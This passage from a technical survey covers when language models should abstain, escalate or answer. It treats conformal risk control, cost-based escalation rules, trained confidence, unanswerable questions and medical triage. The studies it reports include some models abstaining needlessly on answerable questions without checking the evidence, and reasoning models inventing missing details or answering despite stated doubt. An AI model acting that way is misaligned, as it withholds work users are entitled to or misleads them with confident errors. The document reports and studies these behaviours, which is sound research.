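(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

of the questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends calculating this before anything else. A model that is wrong 24% of the time needs to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to meet a 10% limit. On Natural Questions, Kotte's models were wrong 80% of the time on average, which puts the minimum at 78%. Real scores make mistakes, so the true figure is higher.

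This kind of guarantee applies to the error rate among released answers as a group, not to any particular answer. It also has a permitted chance of failing, because the held-out questions might happen to be unusually easy.

### Trying many thresholds

A 95% bound is wrong up to 5% of the time for a single threshold chosen in advance. Someone who tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that passes has 100 chances to get a wrong bound. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of thresholds, so with 100 thresholds each bound must hold with 99.95% confidence instead of 95%. The bound for 6 errors in 300 answers then rises from about 4% to about 6%, and certifying an error rate below 1% requires 757 answers without a mistake instead of 299.

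Kotte instead uses fixed-sequence testing, which starts from the strictest threshold, moves towards more lenient ones, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5%, because an unsafe threshold can be approved only if the first unsafe one tested passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Zong and colleagues apply both kinds of correction to stated confidence, so developers can use them even with a commercial model that returns only text.

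Stopping at the first failure is essential but easy to get wrong. Dong and Shinnou's theorem divides the 5% among the thresholds, but their printed algorithm does not, on the grounds that it uses fixed-sequence testing. However, the algorithm continues past failures and keeps the last threshold that passes, so neither the theorem nor the fixed-sequence argument covers it.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, found a similar fault in an earlier method meant to guarantee that the error rate stays within the limit on average over many sets of held-out questions. As the threshold becomes more lenient, each right answer creates some room under the limit and each wrong one uses up much more. A threshold can therefore fail while a more lenient one passes after a lucky run of right answers.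 They construct an exact example in which picking the most lenient passing threshold pushes the average error rate above the limit. They instead first certify a safe threshold on separate data, then let it move past only a limited number of further answers.

### Changed questions and hidden groups

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a single threshold under several kinds of change. They used three small open models and ARC-Challenge science questions, with a 10% limit on errors and a permitted failure rate of 5%.

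Even with no change in the questions, the error rate exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of 500 trials. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of held-out questions, about 586, but a Clopper–Pearson bound for a single threshold holds at any sample size. More likely, the limit was exceeded because they picked the most lenient of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number of thresholds compared. Their test questions are also a limited sample, so a threshold with a true error rate just under 10% will sometimes have a measured rate above 10%.

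They then set the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and tested it on a set in which half were hard. Qwen3 4B now broke the limit in 47% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 32%. They had defined hard questions as the ones the model was least confident about, and that definition could have produced the effect artificially. When they used another model's confidence to define difficulty, all three models still broke the limit in 31% to 39% of trials.

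Changing the prompt can make a threshold as unreliable as changing the questions does. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3 4B with an ordinary prompt, then asked the model to reason step by step. The error rate among released answers rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Resetting the threshold with the reasoning prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%. A company that rewords its prompt or updates its model therefore has to mark new answers and set the threshold again.

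Moving to a different set of questions is worse still. Kotte tried 16 such moves, all to questions on which the model's overall error rate was above the limit, and 14 of them exceeded the limit. Adjusting the threshold after each answer didn't help at any speed. A monitor that kept checking marked answers correctly certified none of the 16.

Like good overall calibration, an overall guarantee can hide a group with a much higher error rate. One remedy is to set a threshold for each group from that group's own marked answers. In Salem and colleagues' test with more hard questions, this cut violations from 47% of trials to none for Qwen3 4B and from 32% to none for Llama 3.1 8B.

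The full method arranges the groups in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then subjects, then levels of difficulty within a subject. It divides the permitted chance of failure among the groups, and uses a broader group's threshold when the narrower group's doesn't release the answer. On ARC-Challenge, neither of the two stronger models exceeded the limit in any of the 500 trials.

The protection reduced Qwen3 4B's coverage from 85% to 48% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 70% to 48%. It also lowered their error rates from about 7% to 2%, far below the 10% the user had agreed to accept, which means much of the caution was unnecessary. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question, the models abstained on nearly everything. Finer groups give better protection, but each needs its own marked answers. With a 10% limit and 95% confidence, a group needs at least 29 released answers without an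 error before any threshold can pass.

### When to escalate

So far, a withheld answer has simply been lost. Many organisations can instead pass the question to someone else, and this changes where the threshold should be. Suppose a reviewer is right with probability *h*, a review costs *k*, and a wrong answer costs *E*, whoever gives it. Letting the model answer costs (1 − *q*)*E* on average, where *q* is its probability of being right. Escalating costs *k* + (1 − *h*)*E*. The model should answer when

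*q* > *h* − *k*/*E*.

With *h* = 0.95, *k* = 50 and *E* = 1,000, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.05, or 90%.

Subramani and colleagues' general rule for deciding whether to trust an answer gives the same result. Escalating when the model is wrong saves 900 on average, because the reviewer has a 95% chance of preventing a loss of 1,000 and charges 50. Escalating when the model is right wastes 100 on average, which is the fee of 50 plus an expected loss of 50 from the 5% chance that the reviewer introduces an error. The threshold is therefore 900/(900 + 100), or 90%.

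| Cost of an error | Threshold if the reviewer is right 95% of the time | Threshold if the reviewer is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | always answer | always answer |
| 200 | 70% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 94.5% | 79.5% |

If the model can only answer or abstain, the confidence threshold for answering approaches 100% as errors become more harmful, but if it can escalate to a reviewer, the threshold can never exceed the reviewer's accuracy. If the model is 97% likely to be right and the reviewer would be right 95% of the time, escalating makes an error more likely, even if the review is free.

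When errors are very costly, answering and escalating may both be bad options. At *E* = 10,000 and *h* = 0.95, an escalated question still costs 550 on average. If leaving the question unanswered would cost less than that, and less than the model's own answer would on average, the system should abstain without escalating.

### When reviewers can take only so many questions

The rule assumes that a reviewer is always available at the same price. Suppose instead that a service gets 1,000 questions a day and its reviewers can handle 100. If the reviewers are equally good at all the questions, the service should send them the 100 that the model is least likely to answer correctly. This choice depends only on how the confidence scores rank the questions, so badly calibrated scores would work if they ranked the questions well.

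Calibration becomes useful again for deciding how many reviewers to employ. If the 100 least confident answers are those below 70%, the service escalates only those, although the rule calls for escalating everything below 90%. Reviewing a question at 70% would prevent an expected loss of (0.95 − 0.70) × 1,000 = 250 and cost 50, so hiring another reviewer would be worthwhile. Until then, the service has to choose between answering and abstaining on questions from 70% to 90%.

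When questions get harder, a fixed confidence threshold sends more of them to review, so the queue grows. Reviewing a fixed share of questions instead keeps the queue the same length, but the model releases more doubtful answers. Operators also have to choose which of these problems to accept, and the second is harder to notice because it creates no backlog.

Reviewers are more accurate on some questions than others, so the model's least confident answers aren't always the best ones to escalate. With *k* = 50 and *E* = 1,000 as before, if the model has a 30% chance of being right and the reviewer 35%, escalating saves 50 and costs 50, for no net gain. If the model has a 60% chance and the reviewer 95%, escalating gains 300. A service with limited review capacity should rank questions by how far *h* exceeds *q*.

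### Learning to defer

Finding that difference requires a prediction of the reviewer's accuracy on each question as well as the model's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier to make both predictions together. They add one more option, "defer", to the classifier's list of possible answers. The training data include the correct answer to each example and the answer that the expert gave. The loss for each example is

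−ln *p*(correct answer) − [expert was right] · ln *p*(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Every example therefore teaches the classifier to give the correct answer a higher probability, and examples that the expert got right also teach it to defer.

Suppose the classifier's best answer to a certain kind of question is right 70% of the time and the expert is right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the classifier's outputs are proportional to those figures, 0.70/1.80 = 0.39 for the answer and 0.80/1.80 = 0.44 for deferring. The output for deferring is higher, so the classifier defers. In general, a classifier that minimises this loss defers exactly when the expert is more likely to be right, which is the escalation rule with a free review. Mozannar and Sontag also give a version that includes costs.

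Unlike adding a threshold later, joint training also lets a small classifier concentrate on the examples that the expert finds difficult and leave the rest to the expert. But the developer needs the expert's answers to a large set of training examples, and would need a new set for a different expert or for the same one with better tools. The method was also built for choosing from a fixed list of labels, while a language model writes its answers freely. For a language model, it would be simpler to leave the model unchanged and train two scores outside it, one for the model's answer and one for the reviewer.

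### Escalating to a stronger model

The reviewer can also be another model. In a cascade, a cheap model tries every question first and passes those it answers with low confidence to a more expensive model. If the cheap model costs 1 unit per question, the expensive one costs 20, and 30% of questions are passed on, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units per question instead of 20. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) trained a scorer to decide when an answer from a cheaper commercial model was good enough. In the best case, their cascade matched GPT-4, then the leading model, at 98% lower cost.

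The escalation rule applies with *h* as the stronger model's accuracy on the questions it receives, not its average accuracy on a benchmark. A cascade escalates the questions that were difficult for the cheap model, and language models trained on similar text tend to have difficulty with the same questions. A model that is right 88% of the time overall might be right on only 70% of the questions escalated to it. Using 88% would set the threshold too high, and the system would pay to escalate many questions that the stronger model is no more likely to answer correctly than the cheap one.

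The last model in a cascade can also abstain. In *Trust or Escalate* (2025), Jung and colleagues use language models to predict which of two responses people would prefer. A cheap judge decides the comparisons it is confident about and passes the rest to stronger judges in turn. If none is confident enough, the system abstains. The researchers set each threshold using held-out human judgements, which gives them a guarantee on how often the cascade's verdicts agree with people's.

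### How reviewers do on hard cases

A human reviewer's average accuracy is misleading for the same reason, because easy questions aren't escalated. GPQA, a science test designed to be hard for outsiders, gives an idea of how large the drop can be. Rein and colleagues (2023) reported that people who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% of its questions right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Ordinary escalated questions should be easier, but with *k* = 50 and *E* = 1,000, the threshold is 60% for a reviewer who is right 65% of the time and 29% for one who is right 34% of the time. Sending a doubtful chemistry answer to a competent biologist could easily make the outcome worse.

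The way a system presents a question can also change *h*. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi and colleagues (2022) studied people who judged wildlife images that an AI system had passed on. People were more accurate when they knew that the system had deferred but did not see its prediction. Low-confidence predictions are often wrong, and seeing one can lead a reviewer to the same mistake. The experiment used images, so the effect could differ for written answers, which also contain reasons that a reviewer can check. A service can measure the effect by giving its reviewers a sample of escalated questions with known answers, half of them with the model's answer attached, and using the resulting accuracy as *h*.

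## What trained confidence tracks, and where it fails

Training can make a model's confidence scores much better on a test without teaching the model to recognise which questions it can answer correctly. The scores may instead track something that usually accompanies a correct answer, such as how much probability the model assigns to its top option. In that case, the scores will be too high when the model assigns high probability to a wrong option.

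### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency on others

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medical exams) and a set of generated arithmetic problems. The test topics differed from the training topics; for example, models trained on surgery and psychiatry were tested on ophthalmology and physiology.

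The researchers calculated two numbers for each question from the probabilities that the untrained model gave to the options. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Consistency is

1 − *H*/ln *M*,

where *H* is the entropy of the probabilities and *M* the number of options. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability.

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, for a consistency of 0.88. If the question is which planet is largest and the model favours Jupiter, its accuracy is 0.97. If the question is which planet is hottest and the model favours Mercury, its accuracy is only 0.01, because the right answer is Venus, but its consistency is still 0.88. Ten samples would nearly all agree on Mercury, so a score based on agreement would be as high for this misconception as for knowledge.

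Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the test topics was 0.73. The trained confidence came from a probe rather than a stated number, so the change of method may account for some of the gain. The table shows what the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5 9B, tracked on two of the tests.

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
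|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model's predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, but its true accuracy on many of them was close to zero because it reliably chose the same wrong option. The score was still useful, with a high correlation of 0.81, but it missed the errors that a user would find hardest to spot. Across the ten models together, confidence was also closer to consistency on academic and medical questions and closer to accuracy on arithmetic.

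Yax and colleagues attribute the split to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training set included addition, subtraction and harder multiplication. The arithmetic-trained models' confidence followed consistency on academic and medical questions too. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved away from accuracy and towards consistency as the distance from the training questions grew. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation.

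The models learned early in training to base their confidence on how consistent their answers were. Later they also learned how accurate they were on individual training questions, but for academic and medical subjects this didn't carry over to new topics. Longer training on the same questions is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns its accuracy much as an outside observer would, by seeing how well it does on particular topics. That doesn't fully explain the arithmetic result, because the test covered only one topic. A model that had learned its average accuracy on that topic would make the same prediction for every question, which can't produce a correlation of 0.99. The trained network may have become better at arithmetic, since predicting the probability of the correct option is much easier for a network that can work out which option is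 correct.

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3 4B to decide, before attempting a maths problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weighs both decisions equally, the trained model scored 0.80, while agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.78. The trained model's decisions were only slightly better, but they took far fewer tokens, about 151 per problem instead of five full solutions.

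### Errors that every sample shares

The consistency check of Kalai and colleagues roughly indicates how common shared errors are, because most of the wrong answers it lets through appeared in both attempts. With only the question in the prompt, about a third of the errors passed the check in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about two thirds in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already abstained on many questions, which probably removed some of the errors that a second attempt would have caught.

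More calibration training helps with these errors mainly on questions close to the training data. Outside checks can also help, but they have a similar limit. For example, the selector that Terven and colleagues trained on trivia did not transfer well to Natural Questions. A second model can catch a misconception only if it doesn't have the same one.

Retrieval could help by giving the model contrary evidence. But the retrieval experiments described earlier measured errors of all kinds, so they don't show how many confident errors the documents corrected. A published correction is not enough by itself. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims and fake images circulating online. Several chatbots repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published its fact checks.

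### Do models act on their confidence?

A model could have a useful confidence signal but not use it when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, with 1,000 SimpleQA questions that they had converted to four-option multiple choice.

In phase 1, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and calibrated it on another 1,000 questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% right.

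In phase 2, the models could also abstain, and the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and answered 13.4% incorrectly. Its phase 1 confidence was a much better predictor of abstention than the question's difficulty, the question's wording or the availability of relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, a threshold that would suit an error penalty of about 3.3. But abstention fell only gradually as confidence rose, by about 12 percentage points for every 10-point increase in confidence.

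GPT-4o therefore acted on its confidence, but not very effectively. It withheld more than half of its answers, yet selective accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions. With a score that good, an external threshold that withheld the same share of answers would typically leave more than 90% of the released answers correct. Some of the difference may arise because GPT-4o changed its preferred answer between the phases on 18% of the questions.

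Phase 3 tested for cause and effect by changing the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. The researchers averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. They then added this difference to the activations, or subtracted it, while Gemma processed 500 other questions. Without any change, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. The largest subtraction, towards low confidence, raised this to 66.5%, and the largest addition, towards high confidence, lowered it to 7.0%.

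This is good evidence that activity along that direction affects whether Gemma abstains, but weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in being right. The researchers defined high and low confidence by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the "abstain" option. The direction may therefore partly represent an inclination to abstain, in which case adding it would naturally change how often the model abstains. They also estimate that 67% of the effect passed through a shift in confidence, but they measured that shift with a similar gap, so the estimate has the same weakness.

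The direction, whatever it represents, was only weakly related to whether Gemma's answers were correct. A probe on Gemma's activations just before it answered separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. Pushing the activations along the direction changed coverage from 33.5% to 93%, while selective accuracy fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

In phase 4, the prompt stated a confidence threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. With the same prompt, Gemma hardly abstained at most thresholds. The researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. This fits Moon's finding that small changes in the instructions can matter more than the threshold.

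Kumaran and colleagues' main analysis covers four models. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so their conclusion applies to models that already abstain more often than that. In all four models, the confidence a model stated in words helped predict abstention even after they accounted for its token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at identifying right answers.

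### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Familiarity is another signal that usually goes with knowledge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people by looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. A user's question activates by default a group of features that leads the model to reply that it can't answer. Features for familiar names suppress this group.

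When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppressed the "can't answer" features and Haiku answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the features stayed active and Haiku declined. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names during the Batkin question, Haiku answered that he played chess.

A model may recognise a name but not know the fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers. If so, abstention should work better for obscure people than for obscure facts about famous ones. The evidence comes from a few prompts to one model, so other models may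 work differently, and the tracing method only approximates the model's computation.

### Questions that should not get a direct answer

Some questions have no right answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 35,000 of these, collected from 20 datasets, with answerable questions. It divides the unanswerable questions into six kinds, which the table illustrates.

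| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | What was Cleopatra's favourite song? |
| False premise | Why did Einstein turn down the Nobel Prize? (He accepted it.) |
| Out of date | Who won yesterday's election? |
| Subjective | Is it wrong to eat meat? |
| Missing details | My dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram. How much should I give her? |
| Unclear intent | Where is Cambridge? |

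A response counts as an abstention if it says "I don't know", corrects the premise, asks for the missing detail or expresses uncertainty. Most of the experiments described so far define abstention more narrowly, so the rates aren't comparable. A small language model classified the responses, and its classifications matched human labels for 88% of a sample.

The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. They did well on questions with unknown answers but struggled with the other kinds. Size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped, without causing many more needless abstentions.

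In the best-known result, training models to reason lowered abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, including on maths and science. The average covers only two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, each compared with the model it was built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing detail, and sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) provides supporting evidence that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain.

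Kirichenko and colleagues tested the copies of Tülu 3 that its developers released after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, though not on those with missing details. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then made abstention worse. The decline makes sense if every RLVR question has a checkable answer, because the model would never earn a reward for pointing out that a question can't be answered.

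### Have newer models improved?

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the 2026 results vary greatly by model and task. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether six models would abstain when they should, using 6,069 robot instructions, each with an image. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on only 39%. Size again made little difference among three GPT-5.4 models, and more reasoning effort lowered abstention.

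*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the correct option present and then with a wrong one in its place. Abstention rose by only five percentage points on average when the correct option was removed, though it should have risen far more. The increase was statistically clear in just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. The models differed much more in their general tendency to abstain. With the correct option present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time.

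The strongest results come from *EarthRecord* (2026), which tested AI agents that use tools to examine satellite images. Each model made three attempts at each of 12 questions that the available evidence couldn't settle. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of these 36 attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in five. Some of the ten abstained too readily. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36, but also in 39% of its attempts at answerable questions about recognising things in the images, nearly always without looking at an image. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each abstained in 35 of the 36, but in less than 5% of their attempts at the recognition questions. The best models of late 2026 can therefore recognise missing evidence in at least one setting, although 12 questions is a small test.

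### Chatbots answering the public

Everyday questions often leave out details and involve facts that have changed. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the responses to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID. Among other things, they checked whether each chatbot communicated uncertainty, recognised that its information might be out of date, and gave materially the same answers over time.

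Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current. Several stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations, when they should have asked where the user lived or explained the differences. There were a few clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

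Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly can expose an answer that changes from day to day, but not an outdated rule that it gives every time. Full Fact's benchmark shows that the chatbots sometimes left out a warning the user needed, but it can't show whether they were calibrated, because Full Fact didn't ask for numerical confidence.

### What helps with missing information

Training on questions with missing information helps. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) rewarded models for requesting the missing fact, giving an answer that depends on it, or abstaining. This improved their behaviour on several sets of unanswerable questions and largely preserved their performance on ordinary ones. *Abstain-R1*, described earlier, had similar success. Both trained models directly on unanswerable questions, whereas calibration training that uses only answerable questions gives a model no examples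 of false premises or missing details to learn from.

A model can notice that a question lacks necessary information and still answer it, so noticing and abstaining are worth measuring separately. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) divides the number of abstentions by the number of responses whose reasoning identifies the missing condition. If a model notices the problem in 80 of 100 questions but abstains on only 40, the ratio is 50%. An outside program that read the reasoning could catch the other 40, which would be simpler than teaching the model to notice more. But expressions of doubt are not a reliable trigger by themselves. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they also counted more responses to answerable questions as abstentions.

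Retrieval helps when the missing information is public, such as yesterday's election result. It can't find the weight of the user's dog, so the model has to ask. The models in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* learned to ask in a single reply, but not to search for the missing fact or to continue the conversation after the user supplied it.

### A change of subject or language

Confidence can also fail on ordinary, answerable questions when they differ from those used in training. RLCR's stated confidence was far too high on one unfamiliar test and far too low on another. Guarantees on the error rate also often fail when the questions change. The results of Yax and colleagues help explain why. On unfamiliar subjects, trained confidence mostly reflects how consistent the model's answers are, and how accurate consistent answers are depends on how many misconceptions the model has about the subject.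 For example, a consistency of 0.9 might correspond to 95% accuracy in geography but 60% in ophthalmology.

Some of what training teaches carries over to new subjects. Yang and colleagues report that the decision to solve or delegate transferred to the new subjects and datasets they tried, and the AUROC of Wu and colleagues' maths-trained model also improved on factual questions. It is mainly the ranking that transfers, so the confidence scores themselves still need checking. The best-supported remedy is to mark some answers from the new subject and use them to recalibrate the scores or reset the threshold. Retrieval may improve the answers, but it also changes the prompt, so the old threshold may no longer be safe.

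Changing the language causes similar problems. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, found that abstention methods developed in English performed up to 20.5% worse in languages with little training text than in languages with plenty. Results in languages with little text improved by at most 9.2% when the model criticised its proposed answer in several related languages before deciding whether to give it. A developer who sets a threshold using English answers should therefore still check it in each language the system serves.

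## Abstention in medicine

The usual case for abstention in medicine is that a wrong answer can do far more harm than no answer, that the person who receives a wrong answer often can't tell it is wrong, and that a competent clinician is available to answer instead.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) supports the first premise for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Telling someone with an emergency to wait can delay or rule out life-saving treatment, while sending a healthy person to a doctor mainly uses up healthcare resources. But giving no answer can also do harm, since someone with chest pain who gets no advice may wait until morning. When abstaining can do harm, a model needs less confidence to justify answering.

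The second premise holds even for professionals. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found that hospital clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on their own, but only 50% when an AI system showed them a wrong score. Patients have less training and usually no test results to check an answer against. The third premise is the weakest, because many people consult a chatbot when they can't reach a doctor.

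### Exam questions with no right answer

Abstention also requires a model to identify questions it shouldn't answer. MetaMedQA, a 2025 benchmark, tests this by adding unanswerable questions and an "I don't know" option to medical exam questions. Some items leave the correct answer out of the options. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) compares a small OpenAI model with a much stronger one on 1,373 MetaMedQA items.

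| | gpt-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing right option recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable question recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 is better on every measure, and its confidence ranks answers well enough to be useful. The calibration gain is less impressive than it looks, because a model that was right 84.9% of the time and always stated 84.9% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.128, not much worse than GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 also failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions, and on average it gave high confidence to its wrong answers.

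In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five leading models on two sets of medical exam questions, one American and one African. They removed the correct option from half the questions and told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still chose an option on 53% to 82% of the altered questions.

A stricter prompt, which told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident, lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most but became less accurate on the ordinary questions. The other four models gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 altered questions and lost only about one right answer per 100 ordinary ones. That is a worthwhile gain from one added instruction, although most of the errors remain.

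Other exam-based tests found the same reluctance to abstain. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, found that leading models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that adding an explicit option to abstain helped far more than altering the questions, while larger models and more advanced prompts helped little. Handler and colleagues had given the models they tested permission to abstain from the start, so permission alone is not enough.

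Physicians seem to use abstention differently from language models. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), both graded answers to clinical questions and could abstain when they weren't sure. The physicians abstained more as the questions got harder. If a model rarely abstains, a hospital can't use its abstentions to decide which of the model's judgements a physician should review.

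### Conversations and incomplete records

Patients' questions aren't multiple choice, so Handler and colleagues also used 861 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with marking criteria written by physicians. They counted a response as premature if it gave specific guidance when the model should instead have asked for details, expressed uncertainty or sent the patient to a doctor.

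When a question lacked necessary details but contained no obvious sign of danger, the models answered prematurely 81% of the time on average. When a potentially urgent question lacked necessary details, they did so 19% of the time. The models therefore responded to signs of danger much more than to missing information. The stricter prompt lowered the rate of premature answers across all the conversations by only four to eight percentage points, but it didn't cause more needless questions or referrals when the patient had given enough detail.

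GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall rate, 21%, but it was also the judge for the main results. Claude Opus 4.7, the second judge, mostly agreed with its marks.

The exam results poorly predicted how the models behaved in conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five at abstaining on exam questions, but the best on 191 conversations in which physicians tried to provoke unsafe answers. In one, the user asked for notes to send a child with clear signs of appendicitis home with antibiotics, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Even the best model gave guidance it should have withheld in 59% of these conversations, or 51% with the stricter prompt.

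Sometimes a model should ask for more information instead of answering or abstaining, because one more fact would settle the matter. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested this with 50 synthetic patients, showing the models 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each patient's record, for a total of 200 cases. In one version, Qwen 3.8 27B could give a diagnosis or abstain. In the other, it could diagnose, ask for one more item from the record, or defer to a clinician. After seeing the extra item, it had to diagnose or defer.

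| | Right | Wrong | No diagnosis | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 | 68.5% | 76.6% |
| Diagnose, ask or defer | 78 | 30 | 92 | 54.0% | 72.2% |

The extra choices reduced the number of right diagnoses by 27 and the number of wrong ones by only two, which is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis does more than 13 times as much harm as a right one does good. Part of the loss of right diagnoses came from the test's design, because in 25 of the 50 cases with a complete record, Qwen asked for more information when there was none left, and the case ended without a diagnosis.

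Qwen was also not good at choosing what to ask for. It gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving the item it had requested and 57% of the time after receiving a randomly chosen item. Those diagnoses were right 65% and 67% of the time, respectively. The requested information may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, but not more accurate when it did. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra were given the same 200 cases, and the three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of them. The study has no agreed best action for each case, so it can't show which model was too cautious.

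### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

In triage, a single confidence threshold is not enough, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on which way it is wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the two harms without putting numbers on them, so the figures in this example are assumptions. A needless visit to the emergency department costs 1 unit and a missed emergency costs 50. If *p* is the chance that the patient has an emergency, advice to stay at home has an expected cost of 50*p*, and advice to go to the emergency department costs 1 − *p*. The second is lower when

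*p* > 1/51, or about 2%.

The system should therefore tell someone to stay at home only if it is at least 98% sure that there is no emergency, and send them to hospital if the chance of one is above 2%. A general rule of answering whenever confidence is at least 90% would allow "stay at home" at 95% confidence, even though that advice has an expected loss of 2.5, compared with 0.95 for going to hospital.

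Suppose the system can also transfer the patient to a nurse by telephone. The call costs 0.2, and the nurse misses 5% of emergencies and sends 20% of other callers to hospital needlessly. The expected cost of transferring the patient is 0.2 + 0.05 × 50*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 2.3*p*.

| Chance of an emergency | Stay at home | Call a nurse | Go to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
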